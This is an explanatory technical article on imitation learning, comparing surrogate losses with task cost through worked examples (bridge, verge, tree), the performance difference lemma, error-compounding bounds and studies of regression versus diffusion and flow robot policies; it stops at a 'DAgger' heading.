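# Surrogate Losses and Task Cost in Imitation Learning

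## What does imitation learning minimise, and what is it for?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule of behaviour for a task by observing and imitating one or more experts (see the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025). The expert may be a person, such as a driver or the operator of a robot arm, or another program that does the job well but needs too much computing time for everyday use. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot manipulation and video games. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) adds language models to the list, since a model that learns to predict the next word of human text is also copying a recorded sequence of choices.

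Imitation learning trains a policy to act more like an expert. The people who deploy the policy want it to succeed at a task, such as avoiding a crash, putting a cup on a shelf or producing a correct proof. A policy that closely matches the expert often succeeds, but in some tasks it can match the expert at 99 steps out of 100 and fail every time.

### States, actions and demonstrations

Researchers describe a task as a sequence of T steps and call T the horizon. A robot arm that receives ten commands a second for half a minute has a horizon of 300. At each step the program faces a state s, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this is its position, its speed and the traffic around it; for a language model, it is the text so far. The program then takes an action a, such as a steering angle or a next word. The next state depends on the current state,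 the action and some chance.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action π(s) to each state s, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a. The expert's policy is π*. A demonstration records the states visited in one run with the expert in control and what the expert did in each. A rollout is a run with the learned policy in control, where the policy's own actions determine which states come next. Expert states are those visited when the expert acts, and learner states are those visited when the learned policy acts. The two sets can differ greatly.

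The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded pairs of states and expert actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a model, choosing a loss function that measures the discrepancy between predicted and demonstrated actions, and training. The learner never attempts the task during training. Other methods let it try, and rely on an interactive expert who can say what to do in the states it reaches.

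The per-step measure of discrepancy is the surrogate loss, written ℓ(s, π). Four choices cover most of the literature:

- The 0-1 loss is 1 if π(s) differs from π*(s) and 0 if they are the same.
- The absolute loss is the distance between the two actions, ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖.
- The squared loss is the square of that distance, ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖².
- The log loss is −ln π(a | s), where a is the action that the expert took.

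The 0-1 loss suits discrete choices such as words or chess moves. With steering angles and motor commands, a policy can't be expected to match the expert exactly, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a policy cannot in general learn to achieve a small 0-1 loss on such actions. Robot policies therefore often use absolute or squared loss. The log loss needs a policy that outputs probabilities. It is about 0.11 when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

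Whichever loss the designer picks, behaviour cloning minimises its average over the demonstrations. Writing E_π* for an average over runs in which the expert acts, and sₜ for the state at step t, the quantity is

L(π) = (1/T) Σₜ E_π*[ ℓ(sₜ, π) ].

In practice, designers estimate the average from a finite set of recordings. They usually hold some demonstrations out of training and compute the loss on those to check whether the policy has learned to predict the expert in new recordings. However, Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found that the policy with the lowest held-out action error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

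### The task cost, and why training leaves it out

What the user cares about is the task cost. Let C(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, as the user defines it: 1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise. The task cost of a policy is the expected total over a whole run with that policy in control,

J(π) = Σₜ E_π[ C(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Many papers use rewards instead of costs, which only flips the signs. The natural measure is the gap J(π) − J(π*), the extra cost when the learned policy replaces the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that behaviour cloning assumes an optimal expert. The mathematics does not require this, and Foster and colleagues allow any expert, but a policy that accurately imitates a poor driver will also drive poorly.

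Imitation learning trains on a surrogate even when J is the goal, often because nobody can write J down. A person can show a robot how to pick up a mug in a few seconds, but it is hard to write a correct formula for "picked up properly" in terms of camera images and joint angles. Foster and colleagues give this as the motive for imitation. Even when a formula exists, the recordings may lack the costs, since a demonstration lists only states and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore allow for a learner that neither knows nor observes C, and look for guarantees that hold for every cost function with values between 0 and 1.

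A cost that is known and observed can still be hard to minimise. J depends on the policy's actions and on the states those actions lead to, and without a model of the task, the only way to discover those states is to run the policy. Feedback may also be sparse. For example, a robot that stacks cubes may receive feedback only at the end of a run, when it is clear whether the stack stood.

The surrogate is much easier to handle. Yan, Boots and Cheng (2020), in *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning*, point out that a measure of distance from the expert's action is zero at the expert's own policy, whatever the task cost is. So in the realisable case, where the set of policies under consideration contains the expert's, training has a known target of zero. In the misspecified case, where it does not, some loss may remain however much data there is. Yan and colleagues add that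 once the states are fixed, the remaining problem is supervised learning, for which good algorithms already exist.

### Two sources of the gap

Apart from the division by T, the formulas for L and J differ in two ways. First, L uses ℓ where J uses C, so it measures the size of an error, or only whether one occurred, and ignores the consequences. Second, L averages over runs in which the expert acts, while J averages over runs in which the learned policy acts, as it will in use. Either difference alone can result in a policy that performs badly at the task.

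A walking robot follows a route of 100 steps, one of which crosses a narrow bridge. A fall has a task cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost. Policies A and B each match the expert at 99 steps, so each has a 0-1 loss of 0.01. Policy A differs on open ground, where it passes a stone on the left instead of the right, and it never falls. Policy B differs at the bridge and falls in every run. The task cost J is therefore 0 for A and 1 for B.

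The cause is averaging, not missing data, since every demonstration crosses the bridge. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that if one kind of behaviour makes up a fraction ρ of the data and the overall loss is L, the loss on that behaviour alone can be as high as L/ρ. The paper derives this bound for a relative of the log loss, but it holds for any non-negative loss. For the bridge, ρ and L are both 0.01, so the loss there can be as high as 1, and the policy could get the bridge wrong every time.

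Now suppose a road has 100 steps and each step on the verge costs 1. The learned policy steers like the expert everywhere on the road except at the first step, where it drifts onto the verge. The expert never went there, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back, and the policy happens to drive straight on where the expert would have steered back at once. On expert states, the policy disagrees with the expert at one step in 100, so its 0-1 loss is again 0.01. On learner states, it disagrees at all 100 steps and spends 99 of them on the verge.

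This second problem is usually called covariate shift, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists it among the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy. Researchers call it compounding error when early mistakes make later ones more likely, so that the damage grows with the horizon. The 99 here is close to the upper bound of T²ε that Ross and colleagues quote for an error rate ε, which comes to 100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains the weak link between imitation error and success mainly by whether the demonstrations cover the states that arise in execution. This explains the verge example but not the bridge example.

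The first difference disappears when predicting the expert's actions is itself the task. Ross and colleagues remark that C and ℓ may then be the same function. For example, someone building a traffic simulator may want simulated cars to act as human drivers would, so a disagreement is the cost. The second difference remains. The policy on the verge would disagree with the expert 100 times in a rollout, when we would expect one disagreement from its loss on the demonstrations.

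Conversely, an interactive expert lets the designer measure the loss on learner states, but this alone does not make the loss sensitive to consequences. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) imagine a car that learns to drive along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to predict. A method that rewards only agreement with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff early.

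### The performance difference lemma

An identity from reinforcement learning puts an exact price on each disagreement. It needs one more quantity, the cost-to-go. Q^π(s, a) is the expected cost from the present step to the end of the run if the program takes action a in state s now and policy π chooses every action after that. Q^π*(s, a) is the same with the expert in charge afterwards. (Both also depend on how many steps are left, which the notation here leaves out.) The performance difference lemma then says that

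J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ E_π[ Q^π*(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Q^π*(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) ],

and also that

J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ E_π*[ Q^π(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Q^π(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) ].

The first line uses the expert's cost-to-go on learner states, and the second uses the learner's cost-to-go on expert states. For a stochastic policy, π(sₜ) stands for an average over the actions the policy might take. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for discounted rewards. Ross and Bagnell give the version for costs over a fixed horizon, with a proof of only a few lines.

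Imagine a relay in which the learned policy acts for the first k steps and then hands over to the expert. Call the expected cost of such a run J(k). With k = T the learner does everything, so J(T) = J(π), and with k = 0 the expert does, so J(0) = J(π*). The gap between them is the sum of the changes from handing over one step later:

J(π) − J(π*) = [J(1) − J(0)] + [J(2) − J(1)] + … + [J(T) − J(T−1)].

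In each bracket, J(t) − J(t−1), the learner acts for the first t − 1 steps of both relays, so the expected costs up to that point cancel and both relays reach step t with the same distribution of learner states. At step t, the learner acts in the J(t) relay and the expert acts in the J(t−1) relay. From step t + 1 on, the expert acts in both. The bracket is therefore the average of Q^π*(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Q^π*(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) over learner states, and adding up the brackets gives the first form.

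The argument does not depend on π* being an expert, so it works for any two policies. Swapping them, so that the expert runs the opening steps and the learner takes over, gives a formula for J(π*) − J(π). Multiplying this formula by −1 gives the second form. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the lemma differently, by comparing the policies at the first step and then repeating the comparison on the rest of the run.

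In the first form, a mistake counts as the extra task cost it causes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the road with the verge, the drift at step 1 adds 1, because the expert would need one step on the verge to get back. Each later step of driving straight on also adds 1, except the last, which has no later steps to affect, so the total is 99. The largest extra cost that any single wrong action can cause in this form is the task's recoverability, written u. On this road u is 1.

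The second form gives the same total but sums over the expert's states. These are all on the road, where the learner errs only once. The learner itself keeps driving after that error, so the error's term includes the task cost of all its later mistakes, and the sum has a single nonzero term of 99.

In the bridge example, the two forms agree term by term. Policy A's disagreement adds 0 to the task cost and policy B's adds 1, regardless of which policy takes over afterwards.

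*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sets out how the forms also differ in what a designer would need to use them. Evaluating the first requires rollouts of the learned policy and an interactive expert who can be consulted in the states it reaches. The second takes its states from recordings alone, but its weights on errors come from the learner's cost-to-go. That depends on the unknown cost, on how the world responds to actions, and on the learner's own later behaviour, so it changes whenever training changes the policy. Behaviour cloning keeps the expert states from this exact identity but replaces the weights with the size or number of errors.

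### How large an error the bridge allows

The lemma also shows when a surrogate is safe. If there is a constant K such that, in every state, the extra task cost of the learner's action in the lemma's first form is at most K times its surrogate loss, then the gap J(π) − J(π*) is at most K times the total loss on learner states. *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) builds its surrogate on this condition. For the robot on its route and the 0-1 loss, K = 1 works, since a disagreement can add at most one fall. Both policies have a total loss of 1 over a run, so the bound guarantees that J is at most 1 for each, which is exact for policy B but doesn't distinguish A from B.

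With squared loss the constant gets much worse. Suppose the action is now the sideways position, in metres, at which the robot puts its foot, and the robot falls off the bridge if its error there exceeds 0.04. Errors elsewhere are harmless, and no error carries over to the next step. A policy that is off by 0.05 at every step has a squared loss of 0.05² = 0.0025. A policy that is off by 0.5 at one harmless step and perfect at the other 99 has the same loss, 0.5²/100 = 0.0025. The first policy falls off the bridge in every run, while the second always arrives.

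An error just above 0.04 has a squared loss of about 0.0016 and a task cost of 1, so K has to be 1/0.0016 = 625. Both policies have a total squared loss of 0.25 over the run, so the guarantee only limits the cost to 625 × 0.25, or about 156, even though the cost can never exceed 1. For the loss alone to rule out a fall, its average would have to be below 0.000016, about 1/156 of either policy's average.

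A loss that depends only on the size of an error cannot give errors on the bridge extra weight. Absolute loss ranks the first two policies correctly, with an average of 0.05 for the one that falls and 0.005 for the one that arrives. But a third policy, off by 0.05 on the bridge and perfect everywhere else, falls every time despite having the lowest loss of the three on both measures, with an absolute loss of 0.0005 and a squared loss of 0.000025.

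Real manipulation tasks also have moments when a small error matters more than usual. In the cube-stacking task in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm reaching towards a cube can often correct a small error over the next few steps. An error of similar size just before the fingers close can prevent a stable grasp, although nothing dramatic seems to be happening then. Similarly, the most delicate phase of a hammering task came as the gripper lined up over the handle, before it had touched anything. The standard behaviour-cloning loss gives these few moments the same weight as all the others.

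## What does each loss teach when the expert has several good actions?

In the bridge example, the expert had one right action in each state. Often, though, several actions work equally well, and demonstrations of the same situation differ. One person picks up a mug by the handle, and another picks it up by the rim. No single action can match both, and the surrogate loss determines which compromise the policy learns.

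We start with one decision in one state, assuming unlimited demonstrations and a policy that can output anything. Let p(a) be the probability that the expert takes action a in that state.

### Mean, median, mode and distribution

Suppose the policy outputs a single number x. Its expected squared loss splits into two parts,

E[(x − a)²] = (x − m)² + Var(a),

where m is the mean of the expert's actions and Var(a) is their variance. The policy has no influence on the variance, so the best x is the mean.

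For absolute loss, the best x is the median of the expert's actions. Moving x slightly to the right takes it further from every action on its left and closer, by the same amount, to every action on its right, so the move lowers the average loss as long as more than half of the actions lie to the right. When an action has several coordinates, such as the joint commands of a robot arm, robot policies usually train on the sum or average of the absolute errors. The best x is then the median of each coordinate separately, and the combination may be an action that the expert never took.

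The expected 0-1 loss of x is 1 − p(x), the probability that the expert does something else, so the best x is the expert's most frequent action, the mode. When actions are continuous, exact matches don't occur, so every x has an expected loss of 1.

If the policy gives each action a probability q(a), its expected log loss is

E[−ln q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Under log loss, the best policy takes each action as often as the expert does. If the expert chooses actions with distribution p and the policy with distribution q, the expected log loss is the entropy H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)). The entropy depends only on the expert, and the divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

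This assumes that q can have any shape. With continuous actions, designers often make q a Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then

−ln q(a) = (a − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π)).

If σ is fixed, the last term is a constant and the rest is squared loss multiplied by another constant. The best μ is therefore still the mean after switching from squared loss to this log loss.

### Steering around a tree

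A car is heading for a tree. A steering value of −1 takes it past the tree on the left, and +1 takes it past on the right. Any value between −0.5 and 0.5 makes the car hit the tree, which has a task cost of 1. The expert goes left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half.

The mean action is 0, which causes a crash. Its expected squared loss is 1, because it differs from every demonstration by 1. Steering +1 matches half of the demonstrations and differs from the rest by 2, so its expected loss is 4/2 = 2. Steering −1 has the same expected loss, so the crash has half the expected squared loss of either safe action.

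Under absolute loss, every steering angle from −1 to +1 has an expected loss of 1, so training could stop anywhere in that range, including at an angle that hits the tree. The expected 0-1 loss is 0.5 for either safe action and 1 for everything else. Log loss reaches its minimum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when the policy goes left half the time and right half the time, which is always safe. But if the policy is a Gaussian with an adjustable σ, the best fit has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 38% of its draws hit the tree.

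Now suppose the expert goes right in 60% of the demonstrations and left in 40%. The expected losses become:

| Steering | Outcome | Squared loss | Absolute loss | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Passes on the left | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | Crash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | Crash | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| +1 | Passes on the right | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If 60% of drivers go right, the best policy under log loss also goes right 60% of the time and has a loss of about 0.67. The mean steering only moves to 0.2, which still hits the tree, while the median jumps to +1. A small majority is enough to make absolute loss safe here, but only because there are just two options. If 45% of drivers go left, 45% go right and 10% keep straight and brake, the median steering is 0 and the median braking is none, so the car drives into the tree at full speed, which no expert did.

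A loss can also differ between actions that are equally good for the task. In the 60/40 case, passing on the left has 1.5 times the squared loss of passing on the right, although neither has any task cost. Log loss can even be lower for the less safe of two policies. One policy goes right with probability 0.99 and left with probability 0.01. It never crashes, and its log loss is 1.85. A second goes right with probability 0.594, left with 0.396 and straight ahead with 0.01. It crashes in one run out of a hundred on average, but its log loss is 0.68. A policy that always goes right never crashes either, but its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to what the expert did in 40% of the demonstrations.

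### Drawing a new action at every step

A policy that has learned the expert's distribution may still switch between courses of action partway through if it draws an action at random at each step. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) points out that human demonstrators commit to one side of an obstacle, whereas a robot may switch between sides and run into it.

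Suppose the car must steer the same way for three steps to get past the tree, but moves too little between steps for the policy to tell which side it has chosen. If the policy picks left or right with equal probability at each step, all three choices agree in only a quarter of runs, and the car crashes in the rest. Yet no policy that sees only the car's position can have a lower log loss, because the position doesn't show which side the expert plans to take.

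Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated robot tasks to study such effects. Their scripted demonstrator draws a random plan, including a way of doing the task, and usually follows it smoothly to the end, as a person might. On two of these tasks, policies that drew a new action at every step failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations. Policies that used action chunks, here sequences of 25 actions executed without a new observation, did far better. When the demonstrator instead drew a new plan at every step, the difference shrank but didn't disappear, so switching between plans is probably one cause of the failures. Park and Levine suspect that compounding error is another.

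### Losses that allow more than one answer

The simplest way to represent two good steering angles is to treat them like two possible next words. OpenVLA, a robot policy built from a language model with image input, divides each coordinate of the action into 256 bins. It predicts a bin for each coordinate, one after another, and is trained with log loss (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*). Such a policy can put half its probability on the bin for −1 and half on the bin for +1. But the loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so it penalizes probability placed on a neighboring bin as much as probability placed at the other end of the range.

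*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) keeps actions continuous. Its network computes an energy E(s, a), a score that should be low for actions the expert would take, and the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) applies the method to driving and explains the training. For each expert action a, the algorithm generates counterexamples ã₁, ã₂ and so on, and minimises a loss of the form

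−ln [ e^(−E(s, a)) / ( e^(−E(s, a)) + Σⱼ e^(−E(s, ãⱼ)) ) ].

This is the log loss for picking the expert's action from a set of candidates. The energy can be low at −1 and +1 and high in between, where the tree is, so the search ends near −1 or +1. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (Ta, Cousineau and colleagues, 2022) found that these models can be hard to train.

Diffusion and flow policies are now more common. A diffusion policy learns to predict the noise that the training procedure has added to an expert action. To act, it starts from random noise and removes the predicted noise in steps. Flow policies work similarly, and Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give their loss. The procedure draws noise z from a standard Gaussian and a time t between 0 and 1, mixes them with the expert's action into x = ta + (1 − t)z, and trains a network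 b to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

‖b(x, t, s) − (a − z)‖².

To produce an action, the policy starts at a random z and follows b in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

This is a squared loss, so the network learns an average, but only over the combinations of action and noise that could have produced the mixture x. With even odds at the tree, x is pure noise at t = 0 and the average action behind it is 0. By t = 0.5, a mixture of x = 0.5 has an 88% chance of coming from a demonstration that went right. The average is then 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so the flow moves to the right. Near t = 1 the average is almost exactly +1. Positive starting points end at +1 and negative ones at −1, so the policy goes each way half the time. The loss measures error in a direction at some level of noise, which need not rise and fall with error in the final action.

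### Do generative policies win because experts disagree?

Generative policies sample from a learned distribution, while regression policies output one action and are trained with squared or absolute loss. The tree example suggests the usual explanation for why generative policies succeed in robotics. *X-DiffVLA* (2026), for example, contrasts a regression policy, which tends to learn the mean of several actions, with a diffusion policy, which can fit a distribution with several peaks.

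Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks and found little support for it. Earlier comparisons had often paired generative training with a newer network design, so they trained regression policies on the same networks as flow policies, with the noise and the time t set to zero. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, and those tasks required high precision. One was Tool-Hang, in which a robot arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. In Push-T, the robot can push a T-shaped block around either side. Researchers had treated this task as one with several strategies, but the two kinds of policy did about equally well on it.

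They also looked for separate strategies in the trained flow policies. Where a task seemed to allow more than one strategy, they sampled many actions from the same observation and found a single cluster. Then they had the robot execute the average of 64 sampled actions, which would be disastrous in the tree example. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

A further experiment gives less clear support. Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang with new ones from a flow policy that always acts the same way in the same state, so the new demonstrations couldn't disagree. Flow had beaten regression by 78% to 58% with the human data, and it still won by 72% to 64% with the new data, but its lead shrank from 20 points to 8. Disagreement among the human demonstrations may therefore explain a good part of the lead on this task, although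 data from a learned policy probably differs from human data in other ways too. Pan and colleagues allow for some hidden disagreement and argue only that it can't account for the whole difference.

They attribute the missing conflict to high-dimensional robot observations and few demonstrations. Two drivers rarely approach the tree from exactly the same position. If the one who went left started slightly further left, a regression policy can learn to go left from that position and right from the other, with a sharp change in between. In a simulated kitchen where the expert had done the chores in various orders, regression policies produced about as many different orders as flow policies.

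To find out what does help on precise tasks, Pan and colleagues built a two-step policy. The first step predicts the action, and the second receives a scaled copy of that prediction and predicts the action again. In training, the second step instead receives the expert's action mixed with a little noise, and both steps use squared loss. The policy acts deterministically and doesn't learn a distribution, yet it performed about as well as the flow policy. Adding noise without the second step did no better than ordinary regression, and adding the second step without noise did worse. The two-step and flow policies seemed to stay closer to expert-like actions after small disturbances, but Pan and colleagues don't know why. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest another advantage of generative policies, which concerns how errors grow over a run.

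Plain regression has also done well in large robot models. Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA with different losses on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. The model succeeded in 95.3% of runs when trained by regression with absolute loss, 95.4% with diffusion and 90.2% with action bins. The gap between regression and diffusion is about two runs in 2,000, but diffusion took 1.9 seconds to produce a chunk of eight actions and regression took 0.07 seconds. They caution that their demonstrations followed a consistent strategy for each task, so the comparison is little evidence about data in which experts disagree.

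Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, made a similar comparison with another model. These are the average success rates on the same four groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Study | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Diffusion or flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 95.3% | not tested | 95.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | 85.4% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.3% |

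Absolute loss comes last in one study and first in another, so the model and the training procedure seem to matter more than the loss. Kim and colleagues kept the log loss but predicted all the bins at once, in chunks of eight actions. This raised success from 76.5% to 90.2%, a larger effect than they saw from changing the loss. Developers haven't settled on one loss. *A1* (2026), for example, offers its robot model in both an absolute-loss and a flow version.

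Learning a distribution can still help a policy that executes only one action. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict 21 evenly spaced quantiles of each action coordinate, from the value below which 2.5% of the expert's actions fall to the value below which 97.5% fall. The robot executes only the median. This policy succeeded in 99.3% of runs, compared with 97.5% for the same network trained to predict only the median.

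Wang and colleagues also tested a case similar to the tree example. They recorded two demonstrations of a robot arm fetching a can of soup from the same starting position, one with a detour to the left and one with a detour to the right. With nothing between the two paths, an action between the demonstrated ones does no harm, and policies trained with squared or absolute loss succeeded every time. They then put a box in the way, recorded two new detours around it and retrained the policies. Both regression policies now began with a movement between the two demonstrated ones and failed in all 100 runs. The flow policy also failed every time, but it had succeeded in only 3% of runs without the box, so it had probably not learned the task from two demonstrations. The highest success rate with the box, 13%, came from drawing actions at random from the learned quantiles.

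## When does rare disagreement with the expert guarantee a low task cost?

The 0-1 loss counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Still, if the policy disagrees with the expert rarely enough, its task cost stays low even when every mistake does as much harm as the task allows. The classical theory quantifies how rare disagreement must be. It assumes a deterministic expert and a per-step cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1, so the total cost of a T-step run is at most T.

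### Errors on expert states

Let ε be a policy's average 0-1 loss on expert states, meaning the share of steps in the expert's runs at which the policy would have done something else. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

To see why, suppose the expert and the policy run side by side from the same start and with the same randomness, so that the same action in the same state leads to the same next state in both runs. The runs are identical until the policy first disagrees, so the first disagreement happens in a state on the expert's run. The expected number of disagreements along that run is Tε, so the probability of at least one is at most Tε. The two runs cost the same if there is no disagreement, and the policy's run costs at most T more if there is one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

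Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, derives the same result from the performance difference lemma. Each disagreement on an expert state raises the learner's own cost-to-go by at most T, and there are Tε such disagreements on average.

One factor of T is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. The second number is often smaller than T. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) considers tasks where only success or failure at the end counts, so a run costs at most 1 and the extra cost is at most Tε. If a model writes a proof of 100 steps and disagrees with a reliable expert at one step in 1,000, it fails at most 10 percentage points more often than the expert does. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, similarly suggests thinking of T as an effective horizon, set by how long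 the effects of one mistake can last. If a mistake can raise the cost of at most 20 steps, the lemma gives a bound of 20Tε.

The theorem also covers any loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. If the average of such a loss is ε, the disagreement rate can't exceed ε. The log loss qualifies, because −ln q is at least 1 − q, and 1 − q is the chance that a policy giving probability q to the expert's action does something else. An average log loss of 0.11 therefore means disagreement at no more than 11% of steps. (Foster and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee from the log loss by another route.)

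Squared loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss for some discrete choices. Suppose the expert's action a is −1 or +1, and the policy outputs a number x and acts on its sign. A wrong sign puts x at least 1 away from a, so the squared loss is at least 1. The bound fails for a continuous steering angle. An error of 0.1 has a squared loss of 0.01 but a 0-1 loss of 1, so a small squared loss does not bound the disagreement rate.

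### Tasks that reach the bound

Janson gives an example with three states. A run starts in s₀, where one action leads to s₁ and the other to s₂. Steps in s₁ are free and steps in s₂ cost 1. The expert always goes to s₁ and stays there. With probability Tε, the policy goes to s₂ instead and stays there until the end. The expert would act differently in s₂ but never visits it, so the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect its loss on expert states. That loss is Tε at the first step and 0 afterwards, so it averages ε over the T steps.

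The extra task cost is Tε × (T − 1). With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy goes wrong in one run out of ten and then incurs a cost on 99 steps, so the extra cost averages 9.9, against a bound of 10. Ross and colleagues report that the example Ross and Bagnell used has a total cost of (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, because the policy does as well as the expert with probability 1 − εT and otherwise incurs the maximum cost of T.

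Both examples put all the errors at the first step, where they can add the most cost. If the policy is equally likely to err at every step, the bound roughly halves, because a mistake at step t can affect only the T − t + 1 steps that remain. The extra cost is then at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which still grows with the square of the horizon. With the same numbers, this bound is 5.05.

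Kääriäinen found this kind of growth in sequence prediction in 2006. His program learns to predict the next output from the correct previous one and errs with probability ε. In use, it receives its own previous output instead. Ross and colleagues quote his formula for the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula is exact for a sequence of zeros and ones in which each digit should repeat the one before. After the program writes a wrong digit, copying it produces more wrong digits until a second error flips the sequence back. At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound and a T²ε bound of 10. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the total to about 17.7, nearly four times as many.

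These examples show what a policy with a given ε could do, not what behaviour cloning would learn. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning has no extra cost after one demonstration.

Harder tasks do produce quadratic growth from real training data. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, describes tasks with |S| states in which the right action may change from step to step. Some states are so rare that N demonstrations are likely to miss them, and a wrong guess there can lead to a bad state with no exit. The chance of meeting a state missing from the demonstrations at a given step can be of order |S|/N, which corresponds to ε. The worst-case extra cost of behaviour cloning is then of order |S|T²/N, and no method that uses only demonstrations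 can improve on that order.

### Errors on learner states

Now let ε be the disagreement rate on learner states. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the task's recoverability, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The proof uses the form of the performance difference lemma that averages over learner states. Each term in that sum is 0 where the learner and the expert agree and at most u where they don't, and the expected number of disagreements in a rollout is Tε.

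The value of u depends on the task. On the road with a verge, u is 1 however long the road is. If a cliff replaces the verge, a car that goes over incurs a cost of 1 at that step and every later step, whoever is driving. A wrong turn at the first step then adds 100 to the cost of a 100-step run, so u is 100. Swamy and colleagues analyse a similar pair of tasks. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state missing from the demonstrations and keep making errors there, while in CLIFF a single mistake leads to a state that nobody can leave.

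For T = 100 and a disagreement rate of 0.001, the limits on the extra cost are:

| Where the rate is 0.001 | Verge (u = 1) | Cliff (u = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| On expert states | 10 | 10 |
| On learner states | 0.1 | 10 |

On the cliff road, a low error rate on learner states is no better a guarantee of low task cost than a low error rate on expert states. A policy that drives over the edge at the first step in one run out of ten, and otherwise agrees with the expert, has an error rate of 0.001 on its own states but an average extra cost of 10.

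For the same ε, the uTε bound on the verge road is 100 times smaller than the T²ε bound, but its ε is measured on learner states, where a low disagreement rate is harder to achieve. Suppose the policy that drifts onto the verge and stays there now does so in only one run out of ten. Its disagreement rate is 0.001 on expert states but 0.1 on learner states, so its uTε bound is 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, the same as its T²ε bound. The policy has to learn to leave the verge before its uTε bound becomes the smaller of the two.

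Ross and colleagues describe two situations in which u stays small. If the task cost is a count of disagreements, u is at most 1. If the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps after a mistake, u doesn't grow with the horizon. For example, if a mistake immediately adds 1 to the cost and the expert then reduces the extra cost by a fifth at each step, the total is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5.

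An expert's ability to recover does little to help a learner that never sees the expert recover. Rajaraman and colleagues modify their worst-case task by adding one action that leads out of the bad state, which makes u small. The expert never visits that state, so the recordings don't show which action it is, and a learner choosing among at least T actions will often miss it. The worst-case extra cost of learning from recordings is still of order |S|T²/N. A learner that can consult the expert during N of its own rollouts can reduce this to order u|S|T/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is roughly 100 times smaller when T = 100 and u = 1.

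### DAgger

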